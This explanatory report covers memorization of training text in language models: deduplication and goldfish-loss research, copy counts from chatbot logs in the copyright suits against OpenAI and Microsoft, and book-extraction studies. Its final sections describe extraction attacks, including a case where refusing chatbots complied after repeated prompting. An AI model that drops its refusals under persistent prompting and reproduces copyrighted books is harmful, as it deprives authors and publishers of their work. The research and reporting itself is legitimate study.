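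Researchers wrote sequences of 100 tokens, inserted exact or slightly altered copies of each into public-domain books, and trained an existing model with 1.3 billion weights further on those books. They then measured how well the model's predictions distinguished the inserted sequences from similar ones left out of the books, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The score was 0.59 with one copy, 0.90 with ten exact copies, and 0.87 with ten versions that differed from the original in four tokens. When the four changes were spread evenly, the longest stretch that any two versions shared averaged 41 tokens, too short to be found by a search for repeated passages of 50 tokens.

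Near-copies are also common in real data. Shilov and colleagues sampled 2,000 sequences that each appeared between 32 and 1,024 times in the Pile. Almost 30% also had at least one near-copy with at most four of its 100 tokens changed, and 10% had more near-copies than exact ones. The GPT-Neo results related memorization to the number of exact copies in the Pile, so some of the effect probably came from uncounted near-copies.

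*The mosaic memory of large language models* (2026), by the same researchers, measures the effect of a near-copy as a fraction of the effect of an exact copy. The researchers found how many exact copies would produce the same effect as a set of near-copies, then divided by the size of the set. A value of 0.6 means that ten near-copies have about the same effect as six exact ones. Across four small open models from different developers, a near-copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced had a value between 0.60 and 0.65. With half of the tokens replaced, the value was still between 0.13 and 0.19.

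Shared wording matters much more than shared meaning. Paraphrases written by other language models were worth only 0.13 to 0.34 of a copy, and those that kept more of the original phrases were worth more. A sequence with 15 tokens replaced at random, which badly damages the meaning, was worth 0.43. A better deduplication tool would therefore have to look for altered copies but could mostly ignore texts that make the same point in different words.

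To see how many altered copies survive deduplication, the researchers examined SlimPajama, a public collection of 627 billion tokens whose makers had removed about half of the original data by deleting near-duplicate documents. Over 700,000 sequences still appeared at least 1,000 times each, because deleting near-duplicate documents doesn't remove a passage that recurs in otherwise different ones. For 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each, the researchers estimated that deduplicating again with a 50-token search would leave an average of about 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits of each sequence.

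At roughly that distance, a near-copy had at least 0.3 times the effect of an exact copy. If the effects added up, 2,500 near-copies would have as much effect as 750 exact copies, though nobody has shown that they add up on that scale. The estimate also applies only to text that was already very repetitive. One of the researchers' examples is a series of Wikipedia articles on French communes, which follow a template and differ little except in the name and a few facts. Shilov and colleagues say they would not expect a randomly chosen sequence to have many near-copies.

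Searching for shorter matches, such as 20 tokens, would catch more altered copies, but it would also delete useful text and leave gaps in the middle of documents.

### Famous works

Famous books pose a different problem, because people quote them in many otherwise unrelated documents. The opening sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* has 23 words, which is fewer than 50 tokens, so exact search will leave it on every page that quotes it unless the surrounding words match too. Comparing whole documents won't help either, since a school essay and a wedding blog that both quote Austen share hardly any other phrases. Deduplication may delete nine of ten full copies of the novel but leave thousands of copies of its best-known lines.

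The evidence is mixed on whether models can memorize a passage from quotations scattered through the training data. When Shilov and colleagues cut sequences into 20-token pieces and scattered them through the training data, each full set of pieces was equivalent to 0.48 of an exact copy. But that figure measures how familiar the passage is to the model, and familiarity is easier to achieve than writing the passage out. Liu and colleagues tried to make models write out texts of about 250 tokens. They split the texts into overlapping chunks, surrounded each chunk with random tokens, and trained models further on the results. With 25-token chunks, the models mostly failed to join the pieces into the original. Even with 100-token chunks, only some models succeeded.

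A model that has seen only short quotations from a novel is therefore unlikely to recite a chapter, but it may well recite the quotations. Famous quotations were among the passages that survived exact deletion in Liu's retraining experiment.

### Extraction from deduplicated models

Studies of deduplication usually test one model with one prompt per passage, but a person who wants the text can try many prompts and several models. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) measured how much more text this extracts from the Pythia models. It took 100,000 training sequences and varied the prompt length, the model size and how far training had progressed. It counted a passage as extracted if any combination produced the passage's exact continuation.

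Combining the attempts helped because some passages came out only after a short prompt or only from a smaller model, even though longer prompts and larger models extracted more on average. Results also differed between versions saved at different points in training, and combining those versions alone raised the extraction rate by half. Varying two of prompt length, model size and training stage together extracted two to three times as many passages as the standard test.

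More and colleagues repeated the experiment on Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile. The extraction rate was lower, but combining attempts still raised it well above the single-attempt rate. A developer who tests a deduplicated model only once per passage will therefore underestimate how much someone could extract from it.

For these attacks, the researchers already had the training data, so they could supply the exact words before each passage and recognize the right continuation. They also used many saved versions of each model, which commercial developers rarely release. The experiment therefore gives a better estimate of what the models have memorized than of what an ordinary user would see.

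### Training that skips some tokens

Another approach is to leave the data as it is and change how the model learns from it. General methods against overfitting, such as weight decay and dropout, don't prevent language models from memorizing. Differential privacy mathematically guarantees a limit on the influence of any single training example, but it takes a lot of computation and can make the model worse.

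Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, proposed something much simpler. In ordinary training, the model predicts every token of a passage from the tokens before it, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to improve all of these predictions. The "goldfish loss" leaves some tokens out of the score:

loss = −(1/n) Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

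Here xᵢ is the token at position i, Gᵢ is 1 if that token counts and 0 if it doesn't, and n is the number of tokens that count. The skipped tokens still serve as context for later ones, but the model isn't trained to predict them, so it has to guess at each gap when generating the passage. A wrong guess usually makes the output diverge from the original.

Hans and colleagues illustrate this with a calculation. If a model has memorized a passage and gives each correct token a probability of 0.999, it will reproduce 256 tokens in a row 77% of the time. If training skipped every third token, and the model can predict those with a probability of 0.95 from general patterns in English, the chance falls to about 1%. For 16 tokens, the chance falls from 98% to 75%. The method protects long passages much better than short ones and does little for predictable boilerplate.

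Hans and colleagues use a fixed formula to decide, from the preceding 13 tokens, whether to skip the next one. The same passage then has the same gaps wherever it appears, even if one website has put a different headline above it. If tokens were skipped at random, a passage with many copies would lose different tokens in each, and the model would eventually learn them all.

Researchers tested the goldfish loss, a training method that skips some of the tokens, under conditions that almost force a model to memorize. They trained a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights on 100 Wikipedia articles, 100 times over. With ordinary training, the model memorized 84 of the articles word for word. When training skipped a quarter of the tokens, it memorized none. In a more realistic test, they mixed 50 copies each of 2,000 Wikipedia passages into 20 billion tokens of web text. The output of models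 trained with the goldfish loss overlapped with these passages about as much as the output of a model that had never seen them.

A model that skips a quarter of the tokens learns less from the same text. To match ordinary training on 20 billion tokens, the goldfish model had to train on 26.7 billion, a third more. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning showed no consistent difference.

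A much lighter version of goldfish training may be enough. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports tests on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, trained partly on books from Project Gutenberg. The researchers gave the models 50 tokens of a book and compared the next 500 with the original, using a score that allows for small differences and equals 1 for a perfect copy. After 128 exposures, the largest model scored above 0.95 on most passages with ordinary training, while the goldfish models stayed below 0.4. Goldfish training skipped only 2% of the tokens, so learning from the usual number of tokens would take only about 2% more text. Because the score allows for small differences, the low scores also show that these models weren't just changing a word at each gap and continuing to copy.

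But the goldfish loss has the same weakness as deduplication. If two versions of a passage differ in the 13 tokens before a gap, the gap may move, and the model can learn from each version the tokens hidden in the other. Liu's models recovered texts from damaged copies in the same way, since each copy had lost different tokens. Hans and colleagues say that their method comes with no guarantees. The method also doesn't conceal that a text was in the training data. With one false alarm allowed per thousand unseen texts, a test based on file compression still identified more than 60% of the training passages.

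Deduplication is an easy choice for a developer because it takes little computation compared with training, doesn't make the model's predictions worse, and makes accidental copying at least several times rarer. It helps the owner of a particular work much less. One copy will normally stay in the data, altered copies and short quotations often will too, and the people most likely to test the model already have the work's opening paragraph to use as a prompt.

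## How often ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot reproduce text in ordinary use

Researchers who run the prefix test pick prompts that are likely to produce copied text. Most people use chatbots for other things, such as finding a recipe or getting help with an email, and only the company that runs the chatbot can see how often its users get copied text.

Lawsuits have given outsiders access to some ChatGPT and Copilot conversations. The *New York Times* case against OpenAI and Microsoft is part of a larger group of cases in a federal court in Manhattan. The other plaintiffs include the *Daily News* and its sister papers, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept, the digital publisher Ziff Davis, and a group of authors that includes George R.R. Martin and John Grisham. OpenAI had to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and Microsoft provided 8.2 million from Copilot, its chatbot.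 Experts searched these conversations for passages from the plaintiffs' works.

On September 4, 2026, the *Times*, OpenAI and Microsoft all filed motions for summary judgment, asking the judge to rule in their favour before a possible trial (Axios, *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*, 2026). OpenAI and Microsoft included the results of the log searches in their briefs, so most of the public figures come from the defendants, including those that the plaintiffs' experts produced.

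### The counts

OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word copies of the publishers' articles in the 20 million conversations, a rate of 0.00012%, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the news cases. The longest matches OpenAI mentions were 29 and 43 words long.

The publishers' experts also found very low rates in their own searches. OpenAI gives these as 0.00011% for the *Times* and the *Daily News* papers, 0.00002% for Ziff Davis, 0.000008% for the Center for Investigative Reporting and 0.000002% for The Intercept. The experts can't all have divided by the same number. In 20 million conversations, The Intercept's rate would amount to less than half a case, so its expert must have searched a larger set or counted individual replies.

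OpenAI filed another *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the authors' cases. Its expert searched the same conversations for text from 212 books and found 14 verbatim or near-verbatim copies. Twelve were 32 words or shorter, and the other two were 67 and 122 words. OpenAI adds that no copy amounted to more than 0.017% of a book, which is hard to reconcile with the longest match. For 122 words to be that small a share, the book would need at least about 718,000 words, more than twice the length of *A Game of Thrones*.

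The authors searched a larger set of ChatGPT logs that overlapped with this one, and found 31 copies in 108 million conversations.

Microsoft's *Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs' expert, Shawn Shan, found 24 Copilot replies with 30 words that matched one of 212 books. All of the matches came from 10 of those books.

| Who searched | Searched for | Copies found | Conversations | Rate |
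|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | News articles | 24 | 20 million (ChatGPT) | 0.00012% |
| OpenAI's expert | 212 books | 14 | 20 million (ChatGPT) | 0.00007% |
| Authors | Their books | 31 | 108 million (ChatGPT) | 0.00003% |
| Authors' expert | 212 books | 24 | 8.2 million (Copilot) | 0.00029% |

Copilot's rate for books is about four times ChatGPT's, but this doesn't show that Copilot copies more. The searches may have used different definitions of a match, and the Copilot logs were not a random sample. The Verge's *Microsoft says virtually nobody was grabbing NYT articles through its chatbot* reports that Microsoft says the logs were chosen because they contained keywords connected with the news publishers' websites. That should make copies of news articles more common in these logs than in ordinary use, but the effect on the number of passages from thrillers and fantasy novels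 is much less clear.

### What the rates cover

Each search looked only for the works the plaintiffs are suing over. A ChatGPT reply that copied text from another novel, a song or a programming manual would not appear in any of these counts. The rate for all protected text must therefore be at least as high as the rate for these works, but the published numbers are not enough to work out how much higher. The 212 books include several bestsellers, which people quote a lot, so the models may not reproduce other books as often.

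The news and book counts come from the same 20 million conversations, so if no case appears in both, they add up to 38 copies, or about 0.00019% of conversations.

The cases also concern only older models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so the logs can't show whether OpenAI's newer models copy less or more. They might copy less because the company has improved its safeguards, or more because larger models tend to memorize more.

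The rates also come from a finished product, in which OpenAI had trained the models to refuse some requests and used software to check their output. They therefore depend on what the models had memorized, what users asked for and what the safeguards blocked.

The rate also depends on whether it is calculated per conversation or per output. The 20 million conversations contained 95 million outputs, or almost five per conversation. Fourteen copies are 0.00007% of the conversations but only about 0.000015% of the outputs. OpenAI's briefs use the higher figure, which is less favorable to the company.

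Rates estimated from such small counts are also uncertain. Even if the 20 million conversations were a random sample, a count of 14 would be consistent with a true average of about 8 to 23 per 20 million. For the 24 news cases, the range is about 15 to 36.

ChatGPT has so many users that a rate of one copy per million conversations would still produce copies every day. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says that more than a billion people use the company's models each week. If a billion people had one conversation each, that rate would mean 1,000 copies a week, or about 52,000 a year. Many users have more than one conversation a week, so the true number would be larger if the old rate still applied to the current models.

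But most of these copies would be a sentence or two long. A thousand people who each receive 30 words of a novel have not received a substitute for it, which is OpenAI's main point in citing the counts. A news article is much shorter, so 43 words are a larger share of it, though still far from the whole.

### What experts got when they tried to force copies

Both groups of plaintiffs also had experts try to extract their works deliberately, and these tests produced much more text than the logs did.

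For the books, Shan fed OpenAI's models passages hundreds of words long and told them to continue word for word. He made about 5.3 million attempts. Microsoft says that fewer than 1% of them produced a match of 30 words. According to OpenAI, the longest unbroken copy was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, or 0.62% of the book.

"Fewer than 1%" of 5.3 million could still be tens of thousands of matches. If the real figure was close to 1%, an attempt by Shan was nearly 70,000 times as likely as an ordinary ChatGPT reply to produce a copy.

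In the larger news experiments, experts for the *Times*, the *Daily News* papers and Ziff Davis used over 250 million prompts. They also used GPT models that OpenAI has not released and settings available only through its paid developer interface. OpenAI says the experts got partial copies of less than 2.6% of these publishers' works and, on average, recovered less than 4.4% of each of those works, or less than 44 words of a 1,000-word article.

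Here too, a small percentage can mean a large count. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the news publishers together claim OpenAI infringed 10.8 million works. If 2.6% of those were extractable in part, about 280,000 articles would be affected. The real number must be lower, since 2.6% is an upper limit and the total includes two publishers that the test left out, but it could easily be in the hundreds of thousands.

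An average of 4.4% is also consistent with some articles having been reproduced at length. The New York Times (2023) attached 100 such examples from GPT-4 to its original complaint.

In one of two experiments, OpenAI's expert used more than 9,400 prompts designed to make ChatGPT copy 19 articles, one from each of the publishers' 19 outlets. ChatGPT reproduced an average of 2.3% of their content. OpenAI says no ordinary user would think of such techniques, which is probably true, though the experiment used only about 500 prompts per article.

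In the other experiment, the expert asked the models about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in over 68,000 outputs. The experiment was too small to reliably detect copying as rare as it appears to be from the log counts. If one output in 100,000 contained a copy, a test of 68,000 outputs would still find none about half of the time. The result shows that mentioning an article rarely makes a model reproduce it, but it can't distinguish a rate of one in a hundred thousand from one in a hundred million.

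The forced tests show that the models had memorized some of the plaintiffs' text, and the logs suggest that users seldom received it. Microsoft argues that memorization is "more a hypothetical technical curiosity than a practical reality," but this confuses what a model has memorized with how often users receive it. The logs of a model that had memorized thousands of articles could contain almost no copies, because hardly anybody asks a chatbot to continue an old news story from its third paragraph.

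### The dispute over the sample

The publishers say the 20 million conversations are a bad sample and blame OpenAI for this. They had first asked for 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI later refused to hand over the full sample, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to do so in November 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit*, 2025). OpenAI (2025) objected that the conversations were private, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in January 2026.

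In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. In their motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026), they asked the court to forbid OpenAI from relying on the sample, to find that the logs contain, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" copying of their work, and to tell the jury so. O'Brien and Noveck (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, that the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

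The publishers' complaint about deletion covers more than the sample. They say OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the *Times* sued, including chats that users had deleted or marked as temporary. They also say it destroyed almost all the logs from its developer interface and compressed tens of billions of other conversations so that nobody could search them. In May 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete. The publishers say OpenAI kept deleting them.

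OpenAI says it was protecting its users. It says the *Times* wanted it to keep every conversation indefinitely, even those that users had deleted, and that the people in those chats have nothing to do with the lawsuit.

The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI replaced more than a million of the conversations selected for the sample because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of what OpenAI called a processing error. Elsewhere in the motion, they put the total at 10% of the sample, or over two million conversations, which is somewhat more than the sum of these two figures.

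Replacing a tenth of the sample could not have changed the rate much unless the missing conversations were very unusual. For the true number of news copies to be 240 instead of 24, the missing tenth would need to contain copies at about 90 times the rate of the rest. The much larger deletions outside the sample are harder to dismiss. Someone who uses ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might well choose a temporary chat, and nobody can now check whether people did.

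The redactions could matter more, because news stories are full of names, and a search for a long exact match would miss a copied paragraph if the redaction tool had blacked out one name in the middle of it. OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 after an AI tool had blacked out 19 billion pieces of it, or about 950 per conversation. Judge Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI said it had made the redactions "intentionally robust" to protect privacy, and in January 2026, a week before evidence gathering ended, it supplied a version with fewer of them. The publishers say this version still hides many of their names and web addresses.

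The publishers' remaining objection is that OpenAI's deletions and substitutions left too few chats in the sample in which ChatGPT searched the web. This matters a great deal for their claim that ChatGPT copies current articles from their websites, but much less for memorization, because text that ChatGPT fetches from a web page while answering did not come from its weights. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its reply of October 23, 2026, where it accuses the publishers of confusing training with web browsing and repeats its count of 24, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), a page on a site that follows these cases.

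### The older conversations

OpenAI had a separate collection of 78 million ChatGPT conversations, put together by June 2023 and already stripped of personal details. The publishers learned what it was from an OpenAI employee's testimony in 2026. They say OpenAI had told the court for two years that it had no practical way to search its logs for their articles, while an internal project called Giraffe had built tools for this kind of search. OpenAI told the court that Giraffe's analysis was "trying to answer a different question".

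The court ordered OpenAI to produce the 78 million conversations. OpenAI had argued that they came from the same logs as the sample of 20 million and would be unrepresentative and incomplete. After the order, it said the conversations had been available to the publishers since April 2025, on a computer it had set up for them to inspect its training data.

These conversations may come from before OpenAI switched on its output filter, in which case they would show what ChatGPT's users received without it. The public version of the News Plaintiffs' motion describes a filter built to block copyrighted text, but most of the passage about what OpenAI did with it and when is redacted, so the motion doesn't establish whether the filter was running in June 2023.

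The authors may already have searched these logs. They counted copies in 108 million conversations, which is exactly the total of the 20 million sample, the 78 million collection and another collection of 10 million mentioned in the motion. If the number comes from that total, the 88 million conversations outside the sample contained at most 31 of the copies the authors found, a rate of no more than 0.000035%. That would be some evidence that early ChatGPT users did not often receive passages from these books either. It would not be evidence about news articles, and neither of the older collections includes chats with web browsing.

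Judge Stein had not ruled on the motions for summary judgment by November 2, 2026, according to Rijo. The court had evidently not barred the 20-million sample by late October, since OpenAI was still relying on it. OpenAI's online list of filings and rulings runs to October 30 and shows no decision on sanctions, though OpenAI chooses what to include. If the publishers win the sanctions they want, a finding of "systematic" copying would be a penalty for withholding evidence, not a measurement of how often ChatGPT copies.

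The log counts may not decide the main question. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarizes a brief in which the publishers argued in October that copying whole articles to train a model was itself unlawful. That argument doesn't depend on how often a model reproduces the articles.

### OpenAI's four safeguards

OpenAI credits the low counts to four kinds of safeguard:

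- **Deduplication.** OpenAI says that it has removed repeated text from its training data since at least 2019, when it worked on GPT-2. For GPT-3 it added a search for near-copies. For later models it also looked for phrases that recur in otherwise different documents, such as passages that many book reviews quote.
- **Changes to training.** The model does not see the same excerpt again until it has gone through the whole training set. OpenAI also uses dropout and weight decay, two general techniques that discourage a model from relying on the peculiarities of single examples.
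- **Refusal training.** OpenAI teaches its models to recognize and decline requests for copyrighted text. It says that its internal evaluations found this "enormously successful", and that it kept improving the method in 2023 and 2024.
- **An output filter.** While the model writes, software compares its output with a list of training passages. OpenAI uses a Bloom filter, a compact way to check whether a piece of text is probably on a list. The list covers only passages that OpenAI's own tests had found more likely to come out.

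None of these is a prompt filter. The model itself decides whether to refuse, and the filter checks the answer rather than the request.

OpenAI says that the four measures are highly effective, both separately and together, and cites its count of 14 copies in 95 million outputs. But a single count from a product with several safeguards can't show what each one does. It also can't show whether the safeguards together had much effect, because the count would also be low if users almost never asked for these books. To find out, OpenAI would have to send the same requests to the same model with one safeguard switched off at a time. It may have done something like this internally, but it hasn't published numbers from the evaluations it cites for refusal training.

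Experiments by Lee and colleagues suggest that deduplication makes unprompted copying much rarer. OpenAI's search for often-quoted passages can catch repeated text that ordinary deduplication misses. Dropout and weight decay probably do little to prevent copying, since models trained with them still memorize text.

The forced tests don't show the effect of each safeguard separately either. The news publishers' experts used unreleased models and special settings, which may have avoided some of the safeguards, but their prompts were also completely different from those in the logs. Any difference between the two results could therefore come from the model, the settings or the prompts. The 78 million older conversations might allow a better comparison for the filter, if the parties could establish when it started. But OpenAI changed its models and its refusal training during the same period,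 so a fall in copying after that date could have several causes.

The filter may protect some publishers' work better than others'. The News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI searched its training data for *Times* articles and kept those that its models were likely to regurgitate. If OpenAI added these articles to the filter's list, ChatGPT would block copies of *Times* articles more reliably than copies of articles from a small newspaper that never complained. The counts in the lawsuit cover only the works of people who sued, so they would then overstate how well the filter protects everyone else's work.

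### Short overlaps with the whole web

*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) found far more copying in answers to ordinary requests, at least by its own measure. The researchers gave popular chatbots harmless tasks, such as writing a letter or a tutorial, and found that up to 15% of the text they produced also appeared word for word on the web.

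The 15% that Aerni and colleagues found is over 200,000 times OpenAI's figure of 0.00007% for books, but the two numbers measure different things. The 15% is a share of the text, while OpenAI's figure is a share of conversations. Aerni and colleagues also counted any match of at least 50 characters, about ten words, whereas most of the copies in the lawsuit were around 30 words long. They compared the answers with a huge collection of web pages, while the experts in the lawsuit looked for particular books and articles.

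Suppose a chatbot writes a 400-word job application that contains six stock phrases of ten words each, such as "I am writing to express my interest in the position". Those 60 words match text on the web, so the overlap is 15%. The letter would add nothing to the count in the lawsuit, because no match is long enough and no party to the case owns any of the phrases.

Many of these short matches are ordinary English that a person could have written without seeing the matching web page. Aerni and colleagues therefore compared the chatbots' output with texts people had written for the same kinds of task, and found that the human texts overlapped with the web much less. So the chatbots reuse existing wording more than people do, even when nobody is trying to extract training data.

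A few answers had far more overlap than the average, including some that the researchers found online in full. The average overlap fell when the researchers used prompts meant to discourage copying, but some answers still contained long copied passages.

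## Books recovered from Llama models and from production chatbots

Researchers have recovered much more text, including a few nearly complete novels, from other models than the authors' expert got from OpenAI's. They also found that a model can memorize almost all of one book in its training data and hardly a sentence of another.

### Measuring one book at a time

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* covers 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train its Llama models. The researchers picked half of the books at random and chose the other half to include bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta. They tested 14 open-weight models that continue a text, and left out chatbots.

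They repeated a prefix test along the whole book. Each test calculated the probability that the model would follow 50 tokens of the book with the exact next 50, and each started ten characters after the previous one. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, so it took about 27,000 tests. Neighbouring tests overlap almost completely because a model may reproduce a sentence from one starting point but fail from another a few words earlier.

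The researchers then calculated what they call extraction coverage. For a chosen minimum probability τ,

coverage(τ) = (characters inside at least one continuation with probability ≥ τ) / (all characters in the book).

The threshold τ is usually 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 attempts. This is demanding because a model must give the correct token an average probability of about 87% over 50 tokens in a row to reach it.

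To check whether a fluent model could reproduce a book's text by luck, the researchers tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after training on Llama 3.1 had ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, the models had almost no chance of reproducing any passage. Even with prompts of 200 tokens or more, only one of about 62,000 continuations from the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life* had a probability as high as one in ten quadrillion. The researchers also tested Phi 4, which Microsoft says it did not train on whole copyrighted books. From Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, Phi 4 could reproduce only famous quotations, such as passages from the King James Bible and from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

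The table shows coverage at τ = 0.1% for eight of the books. Each model's name ends with its size in billions of weights. Qwen is a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Book | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 1 65B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 2.6% | 34.8% | 96.3% | 58.2% |
| *1984* | 16.2% | 67.3% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| *Ulysses* | 0.6% | 1.6% | 76.1% | 0.9% |
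| *The Hobbit* | 2.0% | 19.8% | 68.7% | 10.6% |
| *The Alchemist* | 2.9% | 11.9% | 49.1% | 5.8% |
| *Beloved* | 0.5% | 1.9% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| *The Goldfinch* | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Most of the 200 books have scores similar to that of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey. A score of a few tenths of a percent usually means the model can reproduce the copyright notice and perhaps a well-known quotation. The score for *1984* understates how much of the novel Llama 3.1 70B had memorized, because the Books3 file includes a foreword and an appendix that the model had not memorized. It had memorized effectively all of the novel itself.

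Larger models generally memorized more, as the GPT-Neo results suggest, but size explains only part of the differences. Among Llama models of similar size, newer ones typically memorized more than older ones. Llama 3.1 70B is only slightly larger than Llama 1 65B, and Meta trained both on Books3, yet the newer model's coverage of *Ulysses* is almost 50 times higher. The study doesn't identify the reason, though it must be something in how Meta trained the models.

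A book's fame also affects how much of it models memorize, but it doesn't reliably predict the amount for any particular book. *The Goldfinch* won a Pulitzer Prize and sold millions of copies, yet no model had memorized more than about 1% of it. Coverage also varies among books by the same author. Among Ta-Nehisi Coates's books, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage was 14.3% for *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 0.9% for the novel *The Water Dancer* and zero for the memoir *The Beautiful Struggle*.

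Lengthening the prompt from 50 to 800 tokens raised coverage of *Beloved* from 12.5% to nearly 80%. For other books, coverage rose a little and then levelled off, so a longer prompt helps only if the model has memorized the passage. Because longer prompts can reveal more text, the percentages in the table are minimums.

### Why an average rate hides memorized books

When the researchers drew passages at random from all of Books3, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 0.6% of them. Very different patterns of memorization could produce that average. If the collection's 200,000 books were equally long, a model could reach 0.6% by memorizing about two pages of every 300-page book, which would give any one author little to complain about. It could also memorize 1,200 books completely and nothing from the rest, and those books' authors would then have much more to complain about.

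The results for individual books look more like the second situation, although copyright notices and quotations must account for some of the 0.6%. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage was below 2% for most of the 200 books and above 50% for 15. Several of the 15, such as *Frankenstein* and *Pride and Prejudice*, are out of copyright. The researchers deliberately included famous books, so 15 in 200 is not a reliable estimate of the share of Books3 books that are this heavily memorized.

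A test of 10,000 random passages from 200,000 books will most likely include none from any given novel, so a novelist can't use its result to determine whether the model can reproduce her book.

The choice of τ also changes how alarming a result looks. For the first Harry Potter book and Llama 3.1 70B, coverage falls from 96.3% at τ = 0.1% to 90.9% at 1%, 75.4% at 10% and 43.3% at 50%. So for more than two fifths of the book, someone who supplied the right 50 tokens would get the next 50 exactly at least half the time.

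### A whole novel from its first few words

High coverage doesn't by itself mean that anyone can extract the book. The sliding test supplies 50 tokens of the real text for every 50 the model has to generate, so a person would need about half of the book to recover the other half.

The researchers therefore tried to generate the first Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B by giving it only the first six tokens of the opening chapter, "Mr. and Mrs. D". The model then wrote the book in short pieces, using its recent output as the prompt for each new piece.

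The researchers used beam search instead of greedy decoding. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations and prefers the one with the highest overall probability, so it can keep a correct continuation even when one of its tokens is only the second most likely. The model also tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the program supplied the next chapter's heading.

The result was a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting, such as the marking of italics, or in details like "Mom" for "Mum". The model also occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. Beam search involves no random choices, so the same procedure produces the same text every time.

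This is the only complete book that *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* reports generating in this way, and the researchers call it an extreme case. They doubt that many people would bother, because "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book." Still, the experiment shows that a model can produce more than fragments.

### Four production chatbots

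The version of Llama 3.1 70B that these researchers used has no refusal training and no filter around it. *Extracting books from production language models* examines whether such safeguards stop commercial products from reproducing long passages. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, the researchers tried to recover 13 books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. Eleven of the books were still in copyright in the United States. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of the 13 heavily, so copying was likely.

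Each test had two phases. In the first, the researchers gave the chatbot a sentence or two from the start of the book and asked it to continue. If its answer roughly matched the original, they moved to the second phase and kept asking for more. They stopped when the chatbot refused, when it wrote something like "THE END", or when they reached a limit on the number of requests. They supplied no text from the book beyond the opening.

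Because an exact match would be too strict for output that runs to tens of thousands of words, the researchers used a measure called near-verbatim recall:

near-verbatim recall = (words in long matching passages) / (all words in the book).

To find the long passages, a program first looks for runs of identical words in the same order in the book and the output. It joins runs that are no more than two words apart and discards anything shorter than 20 words. Then it joins the remaining passages across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100 words. The words in the gaps don't count as recovered.

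This measure does not count copying when a chatbot reproduces 90 words exactly and then starts inventing text, or when it reproduces passages in the wrong order. It therefore tends to miss some real copying, but it is very unlikely to count a coincidental match as copying.

For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the results were as follows. The costs are for the second phase.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest matching passage | Cost |
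|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with a plain request to continue the text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, but complied after repeated attempts. GPT-4.1 took many more attempts than Claude, and refused to continue past the end of the first chapter. The 4.0% recovered from GPT-4.1 still amounts to about 3,200 words. The researchers recovered more of its text in more intensive tests, so it had memorized more than it produced before refusing.

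Harry Potter was an unusually successful case, and most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. The researchers recovered more than 94% of four books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two of these, the Harry Potter novel and *1984*, are in copyright in the United States, and the other two, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, are not. *The Duchess War*, a romance, failed the first phase on all four chatbots. So did *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on July 31, 2025, too late for any of the models to have trained on it. This second failure was expected and supports the conclusion that the long copies came from training data.

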